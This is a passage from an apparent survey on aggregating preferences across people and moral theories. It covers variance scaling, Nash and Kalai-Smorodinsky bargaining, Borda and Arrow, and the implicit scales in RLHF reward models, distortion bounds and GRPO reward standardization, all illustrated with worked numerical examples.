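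The shared measure is also harder to justify for many people than for one, because people have different priors and the variance of Ann's scores depends on whose probabilities we use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that this adds no new requirement, since adding up preferences under uncertainty already requires a single set of probabilities. If people disagree about the probabilities, no social ranking can both be coherent and always respect their unanimous preferences. That is true, but the choice of probabilities still isn't neutral, because a city that assumes storms are common gives patients a different weight from one that assumes they are rare.

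### Variance scaling in machine learning

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied variance scaling to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect reward. Their system learns a separate estimate for each moral theory of how good each action would be in the long run. The paper first describes Nash voting, in which each theory's votes are the ones that serve it best given the other theories' votes. These tactical votes could hide how much was at stake under each theory and could block compromises. *Variance voting* avoids them by scaling each theory's estimates by their variance and then adding up the results.

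Ecoffet and Lehman noted that earlier work had not settled which variance to use when decisions come in a sequence. They average the variance over the situations the system meets under its current policy. Nobody has to specify a prior, but the scale then depends on the system's own behaviour. If the system learns to avoid hospitals, the theories' disagreements about hospitals stop affecting how much each theory counts. The method never rejects an option that every theory prefers, but adding an option can still change the ranking of the others.

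Some later work on moral uncertainty in AI does not scale the theories. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, treat a theory's credence as the share of people who endorse it, then adjust that credence for each action according to the circumstances. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a military blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot's forecasts of who will need the insulin are unreliable, so any theory that relies on them gets less credence in the assessment of the left room.

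In one version, act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. A second theory, which uses rules where it has them and consequences otherwise, scores the rooms 4 and 3. The initial credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4. They stay the same for the left room, because both theories rely on the same poor forecasts, but become 0.13 and 0.87 for the right room, because the second theory has a firm rule about saving lives. The left room's total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room's is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore chooses the right room, even though both theories prefer the left.

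Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. In 1973, four of the six largest departments at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted women at a higher rate than men. The university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, largely because women were more likely to apply to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the robot's choice is acceptable and that designers should reconsider the requirement to follow unanimous rankings.

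The comparison doesn't quite work, because admission rates at two departments are in the same units, whereas the robot's choice depends on one theory's 3 being more than another theory's 1. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, its preferences stay the same, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. Adding a constant to a theory's scores never changes the winner in an ordinary weighted sum, but it does here because the weights differ from one action to the next. This method therefore needs a common zero as well as a common unit. Szabo and Modgil set aside the question of where the scores come from and leave fanaticism to later work.

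## Bargaining and ranking rules that claim to need no common unit

Range, variance and mean-min scaling all put people's utilities into a common unit and then add them. Two other families of rules are said to need no common unit. Bargaining rules use how much each party gains from an agreement compared with having none. Ranking rules ignore how strongly anyone prefers one option to another.

### Multiplying gains

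The best-known bargaining rule comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could both gain by cooperating, in more than one way. The *fallback*, or disagreement point, is what happens if they don't agree. If d₁ and d₂ are their utilities from the fallback, the *Nash solution* is the option or lottery x with the largest product of gains,

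(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂),

among those that leave neither person worse off than the fallback. Each further party adds a factor.

Multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 makes her gain from every option, and therefore every product, 10 times as large, so the same option wins. But a product, unlike a sum, depends on where each person's zero is, as *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) points out. Nash sets each person's zero at their utility from the fallback.

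In an example of Nash's, Bill and Jack barter nine goods, and Nash's rule picks the deal with the largest product of their gains. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, so the product is 60. If Jack had scored everything 100 times higher, the product would be 6,000 and the rule would pick the same deal. With those higher scores, a planner who maximized the sum of their utilities would give Jack all nine goods.

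Range scaling also passes this test, because resetting Jack's best and worst to 1 and 0 cancels the factor of 100, so passing it doesn't show that a rule avoids weighing people against each other. Nash's proof includes such weights, because he rescales both utilities so that each person gains 1 from the solution. He then shows that no available deal or lottery gives them a total gain above 2. The Nash solution therefore maximizes a sum, on a scale that treats everyone's gain from the final agreement as equal.

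### What happens if nobody agrees

In the drone example, suppose first that the fallback is everyone's worst outcome, which scores 0 for residents, shop owners and patients. Each of the four rules leaves at least one group with no gain, so every product is 0. Nash allowed lotteries, however, and a lottery can give all three groups something. If a, b and c are the probabilities of A, B and C, the city maximizes

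a × (0.1a + b) × c.

D gets no probability because A dominates it. The product is largest when c is one third. The rest of the product is then a × (2/3 − 0.9a), which is largest when a is 0.37. The city should therefore choose A with a probability of 37 per cent, B with 30 per cent and C with 33 per cent. The implied weights are 2.7 for residents and 3 for each of the other groups, which give A, B and C a weighted total of exactly 3 each.

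Now suppose the city already has a rule, which stays until everyone agrees to change it. If that rule is A, residents have their best outcome, and any chance of B or C would make them worse off, so A stays. If the existing rule is B or C, it stays for the same reason.

| If the groups don't agree | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets their worst outcome | A 37%, B 30%, C 33% |
| A stays in force | A |
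| B stays in force | B |
| C stays in force | C |
| The city draws one of the four rules at random | A 50.5%, B 24.1%, C 25.4% |

In bargaining, the choice of fallback decides who wins, rather than the choice of unit. That choice is just as political, since a city that makes the existing rule the fallback gives a veto to whichever group that rule suits. Arrow objected to this in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), where he saw no reason to consider only changes that harm nobody "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds".

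The outcome still depends on which rules are on the menu. In the last row of the table, residents do well because two of the four rules give them quiet nights. If an official deletes D, the random draw gives A, B and C a one-third chance each, and no lottery improves on that for everyone. Including D therefore helps the residents here, although it hurt them under mean-min scaling.

Bill and Jack had an obvious fallback, because each man could keep his own things if they did not agree. Nash limited his paper to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. This condition fails for residents and shop owners, because a drone at three in the morning wakes people whether or not they agreed to it. If the two groups reach no agreement, there might be no drones at all or drones at every hour, depending on who has the legal right to decide.

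Engineers who use Nash's formula face the same question. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) recommends it for systems whose users have private preferences, arguing that it combines fairness and efficiency without comparing people. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) applies it to traffic control, but must first set a "reservation profile", a baseline cost for each driver from which to measure savings.

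*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements that affected people would reach. It suggests measuring the ideal agreement by the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline", but the formula doesn't specify that baseline. For someone who can't avoid an AI system's effects, the baseline could be a world without the system or the system as it runs today, and the two choices may favour different people.

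Their proposal also makes the unit matter again. The AI system would choose between methods that use few resources, such as following a rule, and methods that use many, such as simulating a negotiation, by subtracting a penalty for the resources each method uses from its expected Nash product. Suppose a simulated negotiation gives a product of 0.05 with a penalty of 0.02, while a rule gives 0.04 with a penalty of 0.001. The rule is better, by 0.039 to 0.030. If we multiply one person's utilities by 10, the negotiation is better, by 0.480 to 0.399.

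### Equal shares of what each could get

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is a second bargaining rule that uses the fallback but not the product. It expresses each party's gain as a fraction of the most that party could gain, and makes the fractions equal and as large as possible. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that for two people it is the only solution that meets four axioms. Nash had assumed that removing deals the parties would have rejected never changes the outcome. Their solution drops this assumption, which makes sense if people moderate their demands when their best possible outcome gets worse.

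With everyone's worst outcome as the fallback, the drone lottery becomes 34.5 per cent A, 31 per cent B and 34.5 per cent C. Each group ends up 34.5 per cent of the way from its worst rule to its best. This is range normalization, except that the last step maximizes the lowest score instead of the total. In *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, Imai (1983) extended the rule to more than two parties and described the result as putting the worst-off first, "up to a normalization of utilities".

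The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions also treat cautious people differently. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two people divide a pie and get nothing if they can't agree. One person's utility equals her share. The other's equals the square root of his share, so he prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same average. He gets 33 per cent of the pie under Nash and 38 per cent under Kalai-Smorodinsky. The paper calls choosing between them "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser", so better software will not settle how much a person should lose for being cautious.

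Neither rule gives Nadia priority, although she will die unless the last battery runs her ventilator and Owen only slightly prefers to use it for the lobby light. If the battery goes unused when they can't agree, each finds the other's choice no better than having no deal, and under both rules the AI system tosses a coin. If a neighbour who shares Owen's preference joins the decision, Nash's rule cuts Nadia's chance of getting the battery to one in three. Any rule whose result doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's preferences will treat Nadia like Owen if their preferences over these options and the fallback follow the same pattern.

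Using lotteries this way creates another problem. In the drone case, Nash's rule ranks A, B and C as equally bad, since each has a product of 0, but ranks a lottery over them above all three. That violates the third of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which Harsanyi's theorem requires society to meet. Peitler and Schlag find that neither bargaining solution is consistent with the rationality they require of a group's preferences.

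### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the moral theories that someone finds credible as the parties to a bargain. Each theory's gain is raised to the power of her credence in it, so a theory with more credence has more influence:

(u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂.

Bargaining between moral theories needs no exchange rate between their units, but it does need a fallback, meaning the outcome if no agreement is reached. The fallback is even harder to identify for theories than for people, because theories don't actually negotiate and nothing happens when they "fail to agree". Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using each theory's worst outcome, a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with probability equal to the credence in that theory, or doing nothing. They find none of these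 compelling.

The first can be manipulated in a familiar way, by adding a bad option. In the drone case, suppose someone adds E, the rule with noisier drones that scores −1 for residents and is otherwise like B. The residents' worst outcome is now −1, so they gain a good deal from any agreement that avoids E. A falls from 37 per cent to zero, and B and C get 50 per cent each. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that considering only the worst outcomes on the Pareto frontier prevents this, because E is not on the frontier. They add that the same repair works for variance scaling, so it gives bargaining no advantage over it.

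They also found that the answer depends on how many decisions one bargains over at a time. In one example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which puts most weight on extinction, and in common-sense morality, which puts most weight on not killing. Scores for the combinations of choices range from −10 to 10 under both theories. If she settles each choice separately by Nash's rule, with each theory's worst outcome as the fallback, she tosses a coin for each, and the pair of tosses has an average score of 0 under both theories. If she settles them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both. Considering everything together is clearly better, but nobody can put every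 decision they will ever face into one negotiation.

Bargaining is attractive partly because it seems to limit fanaticism. Multiplying a theory's stakes by a billion does not change which option has the highest Nash product. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the approach is "not completely immune from fanaticism", because a theory can also win if its opponent has a bad fallback.

Suppose someone has 99 per cent credence in a theory that scores an ordinary option 1, an extreme option 0 and the fallback −1,000. A rival theory, with 1 per cent credence, scores the extreme option 1, the ordinary option 0 and the fallback −1. Compared with the fallback, the ordinary option gains 1,001 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while the extreme option gains 1,000 and 2. Raising each gain to the power of its theory's credence and multiplying the results gives about 934 for the ordinary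 option and 940 for the extreme one, so the extreme option wins. The fallback scores so badly on the likelier theory that the choice between the two options hardly affects that theory's gain. Similarly, a worker who can't afford to be unemployed may have to accept low pay.

The 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of adding up scores weighted by credence. The version published in 2024 leaves open which is better. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) proposes giving each theory a share of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in it, then letting the theories trade. If they don't reach a deal, the natural fallback is for each theory to spend its own share. This suits decisions about money better than decisions about drones, because the night sky can't be divided into a quiet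 share for residents and a share for shop owners' drones.

### Using only the order

Ranking rules discard the numbers altogether. Arrow worked with rankings because, in words that Gonczarowski and Segev quote from his 1951 book, "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His impossibility theorem shows the price. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting three conditions:

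- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Pairwise majority voting meets the three conditions but can produce a cycle, as it did in the city that kept replacing one of its three rules with another.

The second condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which relative utilitarianism weakens so that strength of preference can count. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, calls the condition an unfortunate idea and blames it on economists' uncritical use of logical positivism, the doctrine that untestable claims are meaningless. He also rejects the usual reading of the theorem as a disturbing paradox. The result does seem less surprising given how little information the rule is allowed to use.

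The *Borda count* does not satisfy the second condition. With four options, each voter gives 3 points to the first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last. Tied options share their points equally.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Shop owners | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Home patients | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | **5.5** | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

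A wins, largely because the points overstate how much the shop owners value A relative to B. On their own 0-to-1 scale, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 1, but the Borda count gives A two thirds as many points as B from their rankings. The Borda count treats every step in a ranking as equal, so it has its own scale, whose unit is one place in the ranking.

The point gap between two options depends on what else is on the list. Suppose someone proposes three slightly more expensive versions of B, which only shop owners can tell apart from it. The shop owners rank all three between B and A, so B's lead over A on their ballots grows from one point to four. B now beats A by 10.5 points to 10.

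### Ranking every possible policy

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) adapt ranking rules to AI systems that act over time. A *policy* specifies what the system does in each situation, and each person has a reward function that scores what happens. A reward function inferred from someone's behaviour, like a utility function, has an arbitrary unit, so the researchers look for a way to avoid adding up different people's rewards.

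Ranking all the policies one by one is impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of situations. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often it leads to each action in each situation. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies she likes less. Multiplying all her rewards by 10 doesn't change that share.

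Adding up everyone's ranks then gives a Borda count for policies. Another option is to choose the policy whose lowest rank from anyone is as high as possible, a standard called *quantile fairness*. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every person ranks above at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the solid, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses the solid's centre of gravity, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The centre does not depend on anyone's preferences, so their algorithm searches for a policy that does better.

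Researchers tested the rules in a simulation where an inspector can check only one of five warehouses at a time. People cared about different warehouses, and the researchers multiplied each person's penalties for incidents by a random factor. With five people who each cared about one warehouse, adding up the raw rewards gave very unequal results, with a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means perfect equality. The index was about 0.02 under both the Borda count and quantile fairness. With ten people who cared about random sets of warehouses, the index was 0.20 for adding raw rewards, 0.10 for the Borda count and 0.06 for quantile fairness.

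The comparison is a fairly weak test of the new rules. The raw sum did badly because its scales were partly random. Range normalization would also have removed the random factors, but the researchers did not test a range-normalized sum. They did use range normalization to measure the results, since the Gini index compares people's returns on a 0-to-1 scale. If the factors had reflected real differences in how much people had at stake, ignoring them would have been a mistake.

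The method uses no common unit of reward but assumes that equal volumes of the solid count equally. This assumption brings back the problem of the menu. We can treat the drone controller as a very small case with one situation and the four rules as its possible actions. Each policy is then a lottery over the rules.

| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count by volume | A 37%, B 33%, C 30% | A 0%, B 52%, C 48% |
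| Quantile fairness | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | A 54%, B 22%, C 24% |

Neither method uses D, but adding it to the list changes their results in opposite directions. With D on the list, a policy picked at random gives residents a quiet night half the time on average, instead of a third, so a policy must offer them more before they rank it above most of the others. Quantile fairness compensates by raising the chance of A. The Borda count favors the changes that make points easiest to gain. Because a small chance of a quiet night now barely improves a policy's rank with residents, the Borda count gives them no chance of one.

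## Scales built into training on human feedback

Developers of language models rarely state a rule for scaling people's preferences, but the standard training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), contains one. Human annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these picks, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

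*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that giving all annotators the same 0-to-100 scale does not make them use it in the same way. If one annotator's ratings run from 0 to 100 and another's stay between 45 and 55, the first will decide most averages. Asking for picks instead of ratings makes each answer a single vote, but the reward model turns the votes back into numbers, and that step needs a scale.

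### From votes to scores

The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two responses, the *Bradley-Terry model* puts the chance that an annotator picks x at

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Fitting a reward model runs this backwards. For each recorded pick, the computer calculates a penalty of ln(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's, and it adjusts the scores until the penalties add up to as little as possible. With only two responses, if a share p of the picks go to x, the best-fitting gap is the *log-odds*:

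r(x) − r(y) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The size of the gap therefore depends on how consistently people choose between x and y. If an annotator picks x 60 per cent of the time, x scores 0.41 above y. If they pick it 95 per cent of the time, it scores 2.94 above.

### Consistency read as intensity

Someone may pick x almost every time because she cares a great deal, or because she reads carefully and never clicks the wrong button. To allow for both, we can give each person i a utility function uᵢ and a *precision* γᵢ, which is high for people whose picks contain little noise:

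Pᵢ(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ · (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))).

If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10 and divide her precision by 10, the probability of each pick stays the same. We can therefore infer the product of the two numbers from her picks, but not either number separately, however many more questions of the same kind we ask her.

Researchers work around this by making an assumption about one of the two numbers. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, study tasks such as couriers judging how hard a delivery route is. They assume that the routes have true difficulties, so differences in consistency show how reliable each courier is. They still need a convention to fix the scale, such as setting the average precision to 1. RLHF usually makes the opposite assumption. The standard set-up, as *The Representation-Rationalizability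 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes it, gives all annotators the same noise level, so every difference in consistency counts as a difference in how much people care.

At the usual 75 per cent threshold, a just-noticeable difference is a log-odds of 1.10. Adding up people's log-odds therefore amounts to adding up noticeable steps, as Argenziano and Gilboa proposed. They stated and defended a moral premise for doing so, whereas in RLHF the premise enters through the noise term without being stated or defended.

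There are good reasons to doubt that the consistency of people's choices shows how much they care about the outcome. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices between answers express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the question is put, and some no preference at all. People can also waver over things that matter a great deal to them. A patient may not know whether a full medical answer or a referral would keep her safer, even though her life may depend on which she gets.

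This invented example shows how much the treatment of consistency matters. Three equally large groups of annotators compare two medical responses, X and Y. Doctors pick X 99 per cent of the time, while patients and carers each pick Y 80 per cent of the time.

| Method | For X | For Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the groups' log-odds | 4.60 | 2.77 | X |
| Pool all the picks | 46% | 54% | Y |
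| Give each group one vote | 1 | 2 | Y |

The doctors' log-odds are ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60, and each other group's are ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. If everyone has the same precision, X has the larger total utility. But the picks can't show whether precision is the same, and doctors may agree so reliably because they were all taught the same guideline. If their precision is 1.7 times everyone else's, dividing their 4.60 by 1.7 gives 2.70, and Y has the larger total.

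RLHF pools the three groups' picks. X gets (99 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 46 per cent of them, so the reward model scores Y slightly higher, by 0.15. Yet the formula assumes equal precision, and with equal precision X is the response that maximizes total utility. The mismatch arises because pooling discards who picked what, so the same 46 per cent would appear if all three groups leaned slightly towards Y. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, shows that pooled percentages cannot reliably identify the response with the highest total utility, even when there are only two responses, unless the chance of a pick rises in a straight line with the utility gap.

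Pooling also caps how much a strong preference can count. Going from 80 to 99 per cent more than triples a person's log-odds but adds only 19 points to the percentage that gets pooled, and an even stronger preference can add at most one more point. *The Sign Estimator* gives an example in which 70 per cent of users prefer a response by 1 unit and 30 per cent oppose it by M units. The majority pick the response 73 per cent of the time, so it gets at least 0.7 × 73 = 51 per cent of all picks and wins, however large M is. When M is 100, the response's average utility is −29.3.

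The paper also derives the weights that pooled training gives to different users, assuming that the differences between responses follow a bell curve. A user's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is the chance that she picks the first response. Someone who splits 80 to 20 gets a weight of 0.16, and someone who splits 99 to 1 gets about 0.01, so pooled training gives the least weight to the utilities of the most decided users.

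Whether this is a fault depends on what the utilities mean. If the 30 per cent really would suffer a hundred times as much, it is a serious fault. If they are just very consistent in their choices, the cap stops them from dominating everyone else, much as range normalization would. *The Sign Estimator* treats it as a fault and uses a penalty that depends only on whether the reward model scores the more popular response in each pair higher. In simulations with digital copies of real users, this reduced the share of comparisons on which the reward model disagreed with the population's average utility from 12 to 8 per cent. The method's guarantee requires disagreement to be symmetric around the average, which it isn't in either of these examples. The method would still choose Y in the doctors example and the response that the 30 per cent hate in the other.

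### The Borda count inside a reward model

Suppose there are more than two responses, and developers have unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score, independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues prove that the scores from the pooled fit then rank responses by *Borda score*, the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to another drawn at random. This is the same as the voting rule called the Borda count, expressed as a percentage.

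The proof is short. At the best fit, nudging one response's score up or down can't reduce the total penalty. A little calculus shows that this happens only when the response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual one:

average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = average over z of P(y over z).

The left side increases with r(y), and the rivals are the same for every response, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

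The mix of responses in the data therefore matters. The town's information service, for example, can give full answers, a referral or a short summary. Sixty per cent of the annotators prefer full answers to referral, 55 per cent prefer full answers to a summary, and 70 per cent prefer referral to a summary.

| Average win rate | Full answer | Referral | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three responses | **57.5%** | 55% | 37.5% |
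| With a reworded copy of the summary | 56.7% | **60%** | 41.7% |

Annotators split evenly between the reworded summary and the original. Adding the reworded version changes the winner because referral does especially well against summaries and is now compared with two of them. Full answers would still beat every other option in a head-to-head vote.

Near-copies are much more common here than in elections because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. How many versions end up in the data depends on how developers sampled and filtered them. The modified fit that Procaccia and colleagues tested on descriptions of Paris weights each response by the share of possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two versions of the summary would then split one summary's weight between them. Halpern and colleagues note that the weights still depend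 on how developers measure closeness. For example, developers have to decide whether a referral that opens with a sympathetic sentence counts as a copy of the plain referral or as a different answer.

Before fitting anything, many developers show each pair to several annotators and keep only the majority's choice, because they regard the minority's picks as noise. A 51 per cent majority then counts for as much as a unanimous one. The ideal fit now follows a different voting rule, the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, full answers come first with or without the reworded summary.

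The two rules also favour different kinds of response. Responses score highly under Borda when most people find them acceptable against most rivals, which can reward compromise or, as critics complain, blandness. Later training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, it multiplies each response's original probability by e^(k · r), where r is the response's score and k is a number the developers choose. If one response scores 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 2.7 when k is 10 and by 148 when k is 50.

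### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

If every annotator prefers one response to another, any positively weighted sum of their utilities ranks the preferred response higher, and so does the ideal Borda fit. Real reward models can fail to do so, because they calculate scores from features of the responses and cannot set each response's score separately.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a comparison implicitly gets more weight in the fit if many others resemble it or if its two responses have very different features. A unanimous preference between two similar responses may therefore contribute so little that the best overall fit reverses it. In their paper the voters are written principles, so a response can get a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

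Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. Changing the data works better. If comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and all have the same length, a linear reward model respects unanimity under some further assumptions, but it can still go against a consistent set of majority preferences.

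Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead let each response's score deviate slightly from the linear formula and look for the smallest deviations that satisfy both unanimity and majorities. These deviations exist only for responses already in the data, so a working system has to use the linear part alone. On real data from a deliberation exercise, a version of the method designed for use with only the linear part produced 16 per cent fewer violations than the Bradley-Terry fit, a modest improvement for a requirement that no side of a dispute would reject.

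### What a distortion bound promises

*Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, measures how bad the result of training can be, given that picks do not reveal utilities. A training method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any permitted system could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half of that.

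The bounds depend on β, which measures how consistently people choose. Someone who prefers one response to another by the full width of the utility scale picks the preferred response with log-odds of β. The table shows how the bounds grow when β is large. Its last column applies when developers limit how far training can move the system from its starting point, as they usually do.

| Method | No limit on change | Limited change |
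|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, one pick per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

*Nash learning* looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in an average head-to-head vote, without using scores. It is unrelated to Nash's product of gains. RLHF does worse when training can change the starting system only to a limited degree, because it may fit its scores mainly to comparisons with a response that the starting system rarely gives. It can then badly misrank the responses available within that limit. If the choice of pairs to compare is skewed, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound.

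The best possible bound is exactly (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1 per cent of the time, β is 4.60 and the bound is 2.34. With no limit on how far training can change the model, the paper's upper bound for RLHF is the square of that, about 5.5.

To see why no method can do better from single picks, suppose that 2.3 per cent of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining people give A 0 and every other response 0.01. The minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks it very slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50 to 50 and nothing in the data distinguishes A from the other responses. Yet A's average utility is 0.023, which is 2.34 times the average of 0.0098 for each other response.

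The guarantee depends on the paper's assumption that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and on everyone having the same β. Together, these conditions imply that no one can have more at stake than the full width of the scale, and that a person's consistency shows how much of the scale her utilities span.

We can apply this to the doctors, patients and carers by setting the value of each group's less preferred response to 0. If β is 4.60, a 99 per cent preference gives the preferred response a value of 1, and an 80 per cent preference gives it 0.30. X then averages 0.33 and Y averages 0.20. A system that gives Y has a ratio of 1.66, which is well within the bound of 2.34.

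The picks would be the same if the doctors were consistent only because of their training and had 0.30 at stake, while patients and carers had 1 at stake but found the question confusing. Y would then average 0.67 and X 0.10, so Y would be the best choice, and an engineer who switched to X to reduce the apparent loss would make the result 6.6 times worse. The picks would also be the same if the doctors had 10 at stake. X would then average 3.33, and the ratio for Y would be 16.6, far outside the bound.

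So the theorem is correct, but the unit in which its "2.34" measures loss depends on the assumption. If the assumption is false, people may lose far more than the bound allows, even if it holds for the utilities in the model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang cite an earlier proof that the best policy can't be determined without knowing how utilities turn into choices. They show that it can be impossible to identify even when this is known. The same caution applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a Bradley-Terry model to users' picks between anonymous AI models. The top-ranked model could benefit users much less on average than one ranked below it.

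### Who is in the pool

A group's weight depends on its share of the annotations as well as on the scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one annotator at random for each question and following that person's pick. The result assumes that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain, and that the system answers with the fitted probabilities. Under these assumptions, a group's weight equals its share of the annotations. If doctors supplied half of the picks in the example instead of a third, X would get 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 20 ≈ 60 per cent and win. A manager can produce this outcome by recruiting more doctors, without changing the formula.

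Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules on four sets of real choices, fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person. On trolley problems and language model responses, people disagreed about which way to decide. On kidney allocation and the distribution of donated food, they mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in magnitude. The fitted magnitude is utility multiplied by precision, so a respondent with large numbers in the kidney data may care more about, say, years of life gained, or may answer more steadily. Respondents who saw the same kidney question again changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time.

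When every participant had an equal chance of being the one whose preferences the system follows, the total fell short of the best possible by between 16 per cent, for kidneys, and 42 per cent, for trolley problems. These totals are sums of the fitted magnitudes, so any problem with the magnitudes also affects the comparison between rules.

One of the proposed remedies depends less on how preferences are scaled. The designer can set a floor on each person's welfare, for example that nobody does worse than under a system that answers at random. Whether Ann falls below that floor does not depend on the unit of her utility, so the floor protects her under any scale. The designer still needs a common unit to choose among the systems that meet the floor. The paper says that its framework makes such choices "explicit and contestable", but that they concentrate power in whoever makes them. It leaves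 the question of who should make them to governance.

### Dividing rewards by their spread

A second scale enters after the reward model is finished. Developers often train on several rewards at once, for instance for correct answers, proper formatting and brevity. A popular algorithm, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

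advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With several rewards, the common practice is to add them up and then apply the formula to the total. The division scales every reward by the same factor, so a reward with bigger numbers still counts for more. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that such a reward can also dominate the standard deviation.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, reverses the order. It standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. This is variance normalization, with rewards in place of people and the sampled responses as the menu. In one of the paper's tasks, a model learning to use software tools receives a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of either 0 or 1. The scores below are invented but use those two scales.

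| Response | Correctness | Format | Plain total | Standardized total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | **3** | −0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **1.02** |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.76 |

Training on the plain total encourages the fully correct response most, but training on standardized rewards discourages it, because standardizing gives more weight to the single formatting failure in the group.

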